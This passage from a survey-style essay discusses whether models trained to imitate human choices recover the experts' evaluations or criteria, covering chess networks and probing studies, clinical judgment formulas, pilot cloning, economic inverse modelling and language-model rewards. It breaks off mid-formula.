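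The human study fits this explanation. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that their simulation may underrate Stockfish's advice for strong players and overrate it for weak ones. For players below 2000, the study largely removes the concern about circularity, because real people played out the games and the predicted advantage appeared. They still played against the cloned policy, so the results partly reflect how well it defended.

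Selecting the positions with the largest predicted gaps also selects positions where the model has overestimated the gap. This problem is probably worst at 2400, where the average gap is only 0.3 points, so a prediction of 20 is more likely to be an error. The study shows that people below 2000 do better with the Valuemax move in some positions, but it does not show how common those positions are.

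Finally, a network's policy and value heads can yield different moves even without human error. The Leela networks described earlier learned from engine games, and they too played better when they chose moves by value, which takes far more computation per move. This objection is weaker for the main simulation, which included the moves people had actually played, than for the human study, where the researchers used the cloned policy to select the positions.

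### How closely choices follow expected results

Experiments on search give a more direct measure of how far people's choices agree with a value head. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the Maia networks' policies and value heads in a search of 50 simulations per move. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest

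Q(s, a) + c π(a | s) √N / (n + 1),

where Q is the average value found after the move so far, π is the cloned policy, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and n is the number that tried this move. A large c keeps the search close to the cloned policy, and a small c gives the value estimates more influence. The table shows the share of human moves that the search predicted correctly.

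| Setting | Players rated 1100 | Players rated 1500 | Players rated 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

Giving the value head a little influence improves the predictions, so people's choices follow expected results somewhat more than the cloned policy captures. Too much influence makes the predictions worse, especially for weaker players. The best setting gives the value head more influence as ratings rise, which suggests that stronger players' choices follow their expected results more closely. Jacob and colleagues think that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. The search changes both the look-ahead and the weight on values, so we can't separate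 these explanations using the table. Errors in the value estimates would also reduce accuracy when c is small.

### What players themselves expect

None of these experiments measures what a player believes about a position. The 1200-rated player in the example might sacrifice the knight because they expect to win 80% of the time, because they overlooked the exchange of queens, or because they prefer an exciting game even though they know the exchange scores better. The choice, the average results and the discrepancy would be the same in each case.

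Narayanan and colleagues found that, at a rating of 800, positions that called for advice featured an exposed enemy king about 19 percentage points more often than other positions did. This pattern was much weaker at higher ratings. They suggest that weak players need help finishing an attack. These players may undervalue attacks on the king or miss the checkmate, and the value head can't distinguish between these explanations.

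A value head also averages over all players with the same rating. A 1200-rated player who has studied endgames may be right to exchange queens when most players at that rating would be wrong to, so a move with a poor average result is not necessarily a mistake for the player who chose it.

Resignation reveals a player's own assessment, at least in positions they consider hopeless. Allie treats it as another move to predict. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the player had not. But the value head can't show whether those players were right to give up. A resigned game counts as a loss in the training data even if the position could have been saved, so if players tend to resign certain kinds of positions too early, the value head will learn to rate those positions as lost.

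## Looking for an evaluation inside networks trained to predict moves

A value head estimates results because researchers train it to. A network trained only to predict moves has no such output, but it may still compute something like an evaluation while predicting. Researchers can't tell from the moves whether it does, since many evaluations fit the same moves. They therefore examine the network's *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

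### How a probe works

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model that reads one fact from the activations. The researcher freezes the network so that nothing in it can change, runs it on thousands of positions, and records the activations at one layer along with the fact of interest, such as which piece stands on e4. The researcher then fits a simple formula that predicts the fact from the activations and tests it on other games. For a number such as an engine's score, a linear probe is the weighted sum

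score ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where each a is an activation, and fitting sets the weights w and the constant b. This has the same form as a hand-written evaluation function, with activations in place of features like material. The formula has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the answer for itself from the raw input.

Even a simple probe can do well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right most of the time. A probe can also recover some information from an untrained network, which passes on much of its input in scrambled form. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights and treat only the difference in accuracy as evidence of learning.

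A probe for who is winning also needs to be compared with a formula fitted directly to the board. If a linear probe can locate the pieces, another can come close to the material balance, the sum of the pieces' values, which is a strong predictor of who is winning. Unless an evaluation probe beats the formula, it might succeed only because the network encodes where the pieces are.

### The board and the players' skill

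Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models only to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million Lichess games. The models received neither a board nor the rules. The larger, 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games that Karvonen sampled had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorized games.

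Karvonen then fitted a probe for each square to classify it as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. Another probe classified a player as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer of each network.

| Network | Contents of squares | Player's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
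| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Strong and weak players make different moves, so estimating a player's rating helps the network predict moves even if the training text doesn't mention ratings. In the larger network, the board was most readable at around the twelfth layer and the player's skill at the last. Karvonen suggests that the network first works out the board and some possible moves, then uses its estimate of the player's skill to help select one.

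### Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. A driving network's activations may reveal the colour of the car ahead simply because the camera image does, even if colour never affects the steering. To test for use, researchers change the information inside the network and check whether the output changes to match. The simplest edit is

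x′ = x + αp,

where x is the list of activations at a layer, p is the direction that stands for the fact, and α sets the size of the change.

Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations, without changing the text of the game. If the network relies on an internal board, its next moves should then be legal on a board without the piece. Across 5,000 positions, the larger network's moves were legal on that altered board 40.5% of the time before the edit and 92.0% afterwards. The edit also made the network's record of other pieces less clear, but the large rise is strong evidence that the internal board affects the choice of move.

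To change the network's skill, Karvonen took the average activations from 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average from 2,000 low-skill games, then added this difference to the activations during play, or subtracted it. The larger network played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300.

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
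|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop after lowering skill is not conclusive, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, although over 98% of this network's moves remained legal. Damage cannot explain the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill, so the network was probably predicting weak players' moves until the edit made it predict better ones.

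The result resembles the *Playing Dumb* experiments, in which Maia-2 at its weak settings contained the information needed to choose better moves than it did. To play better after the edit, the network must distinguish strong players' moves from weak players' moves. But it could do this by storing what each group tends to play, without estimating which side stands better.

### Has anyone read out who is winning?

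Players' moves may contain clues to who is winning. A player who is ahead often exchanges pieces, and one who is far behind may take risks. A network could therefore predict moves better by tracking who is winning.

Literature searches have found no published study that probes a chess network trained only on moves for who is winning, though a few results come close. Karvonen tested for the board state and player skill, but not for who was winning.

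In a personal project, *ChessGPT*, Gillin (2026) trained a 12-layer network on the moves of about 40,000 games and fitted a probe for material balance. The probe's error was low, but it rose and fell across layers in the same way as the error in locating pieces. Gillin points out that material balance is a simplified version of the piece locations, so the probe may have found only those locations. Probes for tactical themes such as forks and pins, which require some grasp of what can happen next, did poorly.

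Zhang and colleagues trained chess networks that outplayed the weak players they learned from. They mapped positions so that those with similar activations sat near each other, and coloured the map by Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances. Positions that were already decided stood apart from openings. The map doesn't measure how accurately one could predict the winning chances from the activations. The training text also included each game's result, so the network had information about winning that the moves alone do not provide.

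Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) came closest to the missing probe in *Maia-2*, the paper that introduced the network of that name. They fitted linear probes for Stockfish's evaluation of middlegame positions, before and after the layers where the network takes the players' ratings into account. After those layers, the probes recovered the evaluation more accurately when the network was set to a higher rating. Their accuracy on simpler facts, such as whether a player had two bishops, did not vary with the setting. The probes also recovered the evaluation less accurately after those layers than before them, perhaps because the network was adjusting for human imperfection. However, Maia-2 has a value head, and its training gave game results as much weight as moves, so the evaluation may come from learning to predict results.

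Outside chess, *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) examines robot policies trained only to imitate actions and finds that a probe can detect signs of coming success in their activations. The researchers also used a probe's scores to help choose among candidate actions, without changing the policy or training a separate reward model. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports detecting coming failures from the same kind of activations. These findings make a similar result in chess more plausible. But some of what these probes detect may be visible progress, much as a chess probe may detect material. For example, a robot that has already grasped a cup is more likely to finish the task, and the camera shows the grasp.

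A successful chess probe would show that the network's activations contain the information needed to construct an evaluation. It would not show that the players' moves had been enough to determine one, because the probe's labels would come from an engine or from game results, which supply the overall level of value that choices leave undetermined. Researchers could then test whether the network uses this information by pushing the activations towards "White is winning". If it does, it should start choosing White's moves as a player who is ahead would.

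### Asking a language model who stands better

Researchers can also ask a language model in words which side is ahead. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier, unrelated system of the same name, a general language model with about 3 billion parameters that was further trained on chess material. The researchers gave it 3,000 game excerpts and asked whether White was ahead, Black was ahead or the position was balanced, using Stockfish's evaluation as the correct answer. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

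The general model scored 31.1%, and the chess version 43.1%. The chess version's score rose to 53.7% when the researchers ended the prompt with an opening brace, which marks the start of a comment in annotated games. A version trained to hold conversations scored about 53% with or without the brace.

ChessGPT can therefore judge positions to some extent, but its training text included 245,000 annotated games, thousands of chess books, and games with engine evaluations written between the moves. The model may have learned to judge positions from the judgements in that text, and the effect of the brace fits this explanation. The test gives no evidence about what it would have learned from moves alone.

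A second test was to pick which of four comments belonged to a given game. ChessGPT was right 38.8% of the time with the brace, where guessing would give 25%. ChessCLIP, a companion network trained only to match positions and moves with comments, scored 63.6% on this test but only 38.1% on the question of who was ahead, perhaps because many comments name an opening or a piece without judging the position.

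### Networks that learn a value from self-play

AlphaZero and Leela learn from games between programs rather than by imitating humans. Studies of their activations show what researchers can find in a network that has learned an explicit evaluation, but are not evidence that a network trained on human moves also learns one.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported the best-known study of this kind. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), they used linear probes to recover a broad range of human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, and traced how those concepts emerged during training and across layers. Tang and colleagues took the same approach with Maia-2.

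AlphaZero learned human chess concepts without training on human games, so a network can arrive at these concepts just by learning to play well. If a probe finds a familiar concept in a network trained on grandmasters' moves, that therefore does not show that the network learned it from the grandmasters' own criteria. The network may have learned the concept because it is useful for playing well, as it was for AlphaZero.

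Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a Leela network for signs that it looks ahead. They used only the part that chooses moves, without Leela's usual search program, and about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. A probe on the activations at one layer predicted where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The same probe on an untrained copy of the network was 15% accurate.

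To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations for the square where the second move would land with activations from a slightly altered position. On average, this reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.6, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations for most other squares had far less effect. The experiment covered one line of play in unusually difficult positions, so it does not show that the network compares several lines, as a search does.

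A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an earlier layer favoured the solution but the final output did not. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present.

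The cause seems to be a learned preference for safe moves, which works well in ordinary positions. When the researchers edited a late layer to make the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

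In 97% of the puzzles where the network abandoned the solution, its value head correctly rated the position after the solution above the position after the move it chose. A network trained on human moves could also choose moves that contradict its evaluation, so finding an accurate evaluation inside one would not establish that its moves follow from that evaluation.

### Good predictions from a faulty picture of the game

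A network has to represent a position correctly before it can evaluate it. Gillin describes a failure in an otherwise standard opening, where White's king had moved from e1 to f1 but the probe still placed it on e1. The network had apparently filled in the usual arrangement.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked systematically for such failures. They trained 24 networks on written chess games, using six collections of games and four training methods. The networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves in at least 99.75% of test positions. The researchers then had each network play against programs that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective program looked one move ahead and chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to something illegal.

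Every network failed in some games, and most failed in nearly all games against at least one of these opponents. A network trained on 16 million human games from the collection Karvonen had used seemed more robust. The table shows the share of games in which the most effective opponent forced it into an illegal move.

| Start of the game | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|
| Moves from the training games | about 39% |
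| 20 random moves | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% |

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network looked reliable because it gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves, which tend to lead back to positions like the ones in its training data. Random openings put it in unfamiliar positions instead. Karvonen's explanation for weak play after random moves, that the network is predicting weak players, cannot account for illegal moves, because Lichess does not allow any player to make them.

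Training on sensible moves also does little to teach a network the difference between illegal moves and bad ones, since both are rare or absent in the record. A move may get a low probability because good players avoid it or because the rules forbid it, so reading the probabilities as an evaluation would confuse bad moves with illegal ones.

Balogh and Jelasity also question whether the boards that probes recover have much effect on the network's moves. One of their opponents tried to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible, and it was among the least effective at provoking illegal moves. When it provoked one from the network trained on human games, the move was also illegal on the probe's board about 81% of the time. In those cases, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out, but the network still played it.

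This seems to contradict Karvonen's successful edits, but Balogh and Jelasity fitted their probes to the last layer, while Karvonen edited mostly earlier ones. In Karvonen's 8-layer network, editing only the fifth layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, close to the 41.0% with no edit. By the last layer, the network has probably already used the board to choose its move, so the board information still readable there no longer affects the choice. A probe for who is winning could have the same problem, so researchers would need to edit several layers before concluding that a network does or doesn't use an evaluation.

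## Doctors, pilots and other experts outside board games

Psychologists fitted formulas to experts' judgments long before anyone trained a network on chess games, and they faced the same question of whether a formula that predicts an expert's decisions also contains the expert's criteria. Most of their experts were clinicians who judged patients from test scores. Outside board games, no engine can score every option an expert rejects, so researchers must compare the criteria they recover with other evidence, such as the expert's own account or the eventual outcome.

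### Formulas fitted to judges

To build such a formula, a researcher gives a judge the same set of numerical cues about each of many people and asks for a rating of each person. The formula is a weighted sum,

J = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ,

where J is the predicted rating, each X is a cue and each b is its weight. Linear regression finds the weights whose predictions come closest to the judge's ratings, without using any information about whether the judge was right. Simple chess evaluation functions have the same form, but ratings are richer data than moves because they also show how far apart the judge places two cases.

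Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, asked how much a formula like this reveals about the judge. Two of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated the same people again several days later. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.95 and 0.83 with the judges' ratings. Once Hoffman allowed for each judge's inconsistency between sessions, the formula explained virtually all the variation in one judge's ratings but left about 18% of the variation in the other's unexplained.

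Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance. Comparing these points directly with the fitted weights can mislead, because regression can give a large weight to a cue the judge never saw. In Hoffman's example, one cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings. A second cue is uncorrelated with the ratings but has a correlation of 0.71 with the first cue. Regression gives them weights of 0.80 and −0.57. Hoffman therefore multiplied each weight by the cue's own correlation with the ratings and rescaled the results to add up to 1, which reduces the second cue's weight to zero.

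The formula predicted one judge almost perfectly, but that judge had divided the points differently from the formula, especially on three of the nine cues. The other judge, whom it predicted less well, had divided them much as the formula did. Two judges are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a formula can predict an expert very accurately without matching the expert's account of what mattered.

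In another case, a counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and described looking for patterns among them. For example, one pair of scores counted only when both were quite high or quite low. Hoffman built a formula that included these patterns, and its results correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum of the eight scores. The psychologist had also overstated the importance of the patterns. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that this was perhaps a reckless conclusion to draw from one person.

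Even so, the plain sum's success does not prove that the psychologist was adding scores. Hoffman pointed out that X + Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²) give identical ratings when the scores are positive, although they describe different calculations. He called such formulas *paramorphic*, meaning that they can predict a judge's ratings without describing how the judge thinks. The term comes from mineralogy, where a chemical formula can be correct but incomplete. Calcite and aragonite, for example, have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures.

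### When the formula beats the judge

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) found that these formulas are often more accurate than the people they imitate. He used data from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Clinicians had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic.

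The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they came from. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

He explained the result with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

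judge's accuracy = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well the fitted formula predicts the judge's judgments. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and C is the correlation between their errors. The fitted formula's accuracy in predicting the diagnosis is G Rₑ.

On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. A weighted sum can express about 0.24 of the judge's accuracy but not the remaining 0.05 or so. Replacing the judge with the formula gains about 0.07 by applying the weights consistently and loses the 0.05. The formula is therefore slightly more accurate overall, even though it lacks some real skill that the judges had.

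Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings raised accuracy to 0.35. Averaging cancels individual errors, much as a chess clone does at a low sampling temperature. A formula fitted to the averages scored 0.33, so it did not improve accuracy further once averaging had removed most of the inconsistency.

*Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later analysis of Meehl's data, reports that formulas fit the clinicians' ratings better when they include how widely the scores in a patient's profile are scattered. In another analysis of the data, *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, Ganzach (2000) compared the weights in the clinicians' formulas with the weights that best predict the diagnosis. He concluded that clinicians gave far too much weight to signs of pathology compared with other information. A formula that predicts well is not enough to support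 this conclusion, because the conclusion is about the weights themselves.

### Random weights do almost as well

A common explanation for Goldberg's result was that the formula extracts the judge's policy and removes the noise. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) pointed out that testing this explanation requires comparing the judge's weights with weights from other sources. If the formula works because it contains the judge's expertise, the judge's weights should predict better.

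Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, therefore chose the size of each weight at random. They put all the cues on the same scale and made each one count in the right direction, so that a higher test score, for example, always raised a student's predicted grades. They made 10,000 such formulas for each of five tasks. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

| Outcome and judges | Judges | Formulas of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
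|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades, Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades, Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, trained volunteers | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than either in every task. Dawes concluded that if random weights do equally well, the judge can't be "following valid principles but following them poorly", except in knowing whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction.

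Changing the weights in a weighted sum often has little effect on the total. Suppose a judge rates every case by 2X + Y, where X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale. A formula that counts the cues equally, X + Y, has a correlation of 0.95 with the judge's ratings. Even X + 2Y, which reverses the weights, has a correlation of 0.80. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as test scores often do, these figures rise to 0.98 and 0.93.

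The formula had the importance of the judge's criteria backwards, but a researcher who found a correlation of 0.93 might well believe that it contained those criteria. Real judges are inconsistent, which makes rival sets of weights even harder to tell apart. Good prediction is therefore fair evidence that a formula includes useful cues and counts them in the right direction, but weak evidence of how much each cue matters to the judge. Similarly, the professionals' moves hardly determined the value of the promoted lance in Hoki and Kaneko's shogi program.

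The ellipses are a rare case where a formula can be compared with a known rule. The experimenters assigned each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, eccentricity and greyness. An equally weighted sum of these features involves no multiplication, yet it has a correlation of 0.97 with the assigned values.

Weights matter more when the cues conflict. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the formula with their weights swapped correlates at only 0.50 with the judge's ratings. Researchers who want to recover a judge's weights should therefore include many cases in which one cue is high and the other is low, even if such cases are rare in practice.

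The way researchers express the cues also affects whether the formulas do better than the experts. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby found that 77% of the officers did better than the formulas fitted to them. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, many of which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the formulas did better than the officers.

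### Clones of pilots

A pilot's judgement is harder to put into a formula because each action changes the situation the pilot faces next. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) trained programs to fly a simulated aircraft by copying people. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, making two turns, lining up with the runway and landing. The simulator recorded each control action together with the state of the aircraft a little earlier, to allow for reaction time.

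A learning program turned each pilot's records into decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no questions that lead to a control setting. It built a separate tree for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages of the flight. The researchers themselves wrote the rules for moving from one stage to the next.

The clones could fly the whole route and land. They flew very smoothly because the learning program had discarded many of the pilots' inconsistent actions, much as Goldberg's formulas removed his judges' inconsistency.

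One of the take-off rules shows that the clones lacked the pilot's apparent targets. Once the aircraft is moving, the rule pulls the stick back until the nose reaches an elevation of 4, then levels the stick. Because of the built-in delay, the nose continues to about 11, close to the angle the pilot usually reached. The rule does not contain the pilot's apparent target of 11, and it works only as long as the delay and the aircraft's response stay the same.

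Bain and Sammut explain that such a clone can fail completely in situations outside its training data. It has no representation of the goal of its actions, so it can't find another way to reach that goal. Adding disturbances to the training flights helped only somewhat. The trees were also hard to read, and those for landing took up 8,542 lines of code.

### Looking for the pilot's subgoals

Bratko (1997) argued that an operator's skill would ideally be understood in terms of goals, subgoals and the causal relations between actions and conditions. Several researchers tried to make clones more robust by separating the pilot's goals from how the controls affect the aircraft.

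One early method, CHURPS, relied on experts to supply much of this knowledge by hand. CHURPS needed far more detail than the original pilots had received. For one turn, the pilots were told to go left at a certain distance until the compass heading was between 140 and 180 degrees. The CHURPS version also specified a roll of about 25 degrees and target ranges for pitch, airspeed and climb speed. The pilots must have chosen values like these themselves, and a clone of their actions contains them only implicitly.

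Bain and Sammut's own method, GRAIL, tries to learn such targets from recorded flights. In one example, it works in three steps:

1. A goal rule sets a target for the nose. Between about 68 and 1,919 feet, the target elevation is 100 in the simulator's units. It then falls to 40, and to 20 near 2,000 feet.
2. The program subtracts the current elevation from the target to find the change it needs.
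3. An effect rule supplies the control setting. For a change of 3, for example, it sets the elevators to −0.28.

GRAIL learned take-off from a single flight and produced 65 lines of code, while the older method used 30 flights and produced 221 lines. But GRAIL had not yet managed to land, and Bain and Sammut had not confirmed that it coped better with new conditions. They also acknowledged that its goal rules used only height and distance from the runway and lacked many features a human pilot might use.

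Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, gave the clone its goals instead of inferring them. A pilot flew 90 level turns in a simulated F-16, each with a randomly chosen altitude, bank angle and final heading. The clone learned to decide whether the aircraft had strayed from these targets and how large a correction to make. It completed all 90 turns without crashing, including the half it had not trained on. Its average error in climb rate was about 95 feet per minute, compared with 194 for the pilot. The study shows how much a clone gains from explicit goals, but it does not show that a clone can discover them.

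In *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut (2004) had pilots fly through eight square "windows" in the sky before landing. Their program learned a simple model that predicts the aircraft's roll, pitch and airspeed one second later. Separately, it learned what state the pilot tried to reach in each situation. The resulting clone of the pilot picks the action whose predicted result is closest to that state.

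The rules it found are easy to read. The further left the next window is, the more the aircraft should roll left, and the higher the window, the more steeply it should climb. The rules for a more experienced pilot also allowed for the flaps, which a beginner had not used. Like Dawes's random formulas, these rules give only the direction of each effect, so the researchers had to turn them into numbers before the clone could fly. Šuc and colleagues found the resulting clones simpler and more robust than clones that map situations directly to actions.

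These rules capture how a pilot steers towards a window, but the researchers had chosen the windows. Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, reused learned manoeuvres on a flight path that also included new ones. This is a modest test of whether a clone still works when circumstances change, and a clone that only links situations to actions would probably fail it.

Researchers judged the recovered subgoals mainly by how well the clones flew. A subgoal can work well in flight without being the one the pilot had in mind, and checking whether the two match would require evidence such as the pilot's own account.

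### Costs inferred from engine replacements

In a 1987 study of bus maintenance, John Rust tried to recover an expert's costs directly. The expert, Harold Zurcher, ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, but waiting too long risks a breakdown. Rust had ten years of monthly records of mileage and engine replacements for 104 buses.

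Suppose, using invented numbers, that Zurcher replaces 2% of engines each month at 150,000 miles and 8% at 250,000. Under softmax choice, keeping the engine is better than replacing it by log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9 units, at the lower mileage and by log(0.92/0.08), or 2.4 units, at the higher one. The difference of about 1.5 units reflects higher running costs, both now and in later months. To separate current costs from later ones, the researcher adjusts the estimated costs until the recorded decisions are as probable as possible, using a loop like that of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

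Rawat and Rust set out the assumptions behind this kind of model. Applied to the buses, they are:

- Zurcher minimises his expected costs over time and knows how quickly the buses accumulate miles.
- He notices things that are missing from the records, such as a strange noise, and these add a random amount to the payoff of each option, as in the economic account of softmax choice.
- For a given mileage, the random amounts in one month are unrelated to those in the next. An engine that sounds bad in March is therefore no more likely than any other to sound bad in April.

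The last assumption is doubtful because engine faults tend to persist. The researcher also needs a formula for how running costs rise with mileage and a value for how much Zurcher discounts the future. A manager who hardly thinks ahead but greatly dislikes running old engines could leave much the same record as a patient one who dislikes them less.

Rust tested whether Zurcher's decisions were consistent with the model. Such a test can reveal a poor fit, but the theorems on identification show that different sets of costs can fit the same decisions equally well. The company's accounts offer a more independent check, since they could show what engines and repairs cost. They would not show how much customer goodwill Zurcher thought the company lost from a breakdown, which the model includes in running costs.

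A price change would be a further check. If the price of an engine doubled, a clone of Zurcher's past decisions would go on replacing engines at the same mileages, whereas the fitted model would predict that he waits longer. Economists estimate preferences largely to make predictions like this. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their choices under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. It predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Past data could not test this prediction directly, because the car tax had hardly varied.

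### Treatment decisions and table tennis

Kang says these methods could also be applied to doctors' treatment decisions, since researchers may want to measure how doctors weigh risks against benefits. In 2021, Ioana Bica and colleagues proposed a form of inverse reinforcement learning that estimates from patient records what would happen under each possible treatment. It then infers how much the doctor cares about each predicted result, such as shrinking a tumour or avoiding side effects.

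This makes the recovered criteria easy to read, but it assumes that the doctor expects the same results as the model. If a doctor overestimates a drug's side effects and so prescribes it less, the method will overstate how much the doctor cares about side effects. Asking the doctor what they expected from each treatment would help separate the mistaken belief from the preference.

Agreement between the recovered criteria and a clinical guideline shows that the doctors acted as the guideline recommends, but not why. They may share its reasoning or follow it because the hospital requires them to, and the records would look much the same either way.

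Outcomes can show whether the criteria are good, but not whether the doctor uses them. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded various features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival. A system trained on the survival times would therefore have found useful criteria in the doctors' observations, but would have combined those observations differently than the doctors did.

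Katharina Muelling and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to table tennis in 2014. They recorded matches between players of different skill levels and styles, and inferred from them a reward for where and how a player returns the ball. The inferred reward contained enough information about strategy to distinguish the expert from the other players.

This comparison shows that the reward reflects real differences in how people play, but those differences may come from ability rather than goals. A beginner may know that a fast ball close to the edge of the table is the best return but avoid it because they would probably miss. Unless the model accounts for that risk, it will treat the safer shot as a preference. Asking players where they were aiming, or having them choose between returns shown on video, would help separate strategy from ability.

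## Language models and the reward implied by next-word prediction

A language model learns to write by predicting text written by people, including doctors, chess annotators and other experts. Some researchers argue that a model trained this way already contains a reward. One can be calculated from the model's output, but it contains less information about the writers than their argument implies.

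### Writers as the experts

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far corresponds to the chess position, the next token corresponds to the choice of move, and the loss is the same −log π(a | s) that trains a cloned chess network. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from websites, books and other sources. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training it with the same loss on a smaller collection of good answers. Both stages are therefore behavioural cloning, as *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

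The people who wrote a language model's training text vary much more than the players in a collection of grandmaster games. They include novices as well as experts, and their goals differ, so the model has to infer from the preceding text what kind of writer would continue it. The text also omits much of what guided the writer. For example, a doctor may write "start antibiotics" because of how a patient looked, without describing the patient's appearance in the note.

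Choosing a token just adds it to the end of the text, and these simple dynamics make the reward harder to identify. Each position is the text so far, and only one sequence of choices leads to it, so a researcher can rewrite any reward for a choice as a reward for the position that follows. In some environments, assuming that the reward depends only on position is enough to identify it, but here that assumption rules nothing out. Researchers also can't observe the same writers under different dynamics, which could help identify the reward.

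### From output scores to a reward

A language model first computes a raw score for each possible token, called a *logit*, and a softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues treat the logits as action values. At a temperature of 1, the value of a position is then V(s) = log Σ exp(logit(s, b)), where the sum runs over all tokens b. As in inverse Q-learning, the reward is the action value minus the value of the next position:

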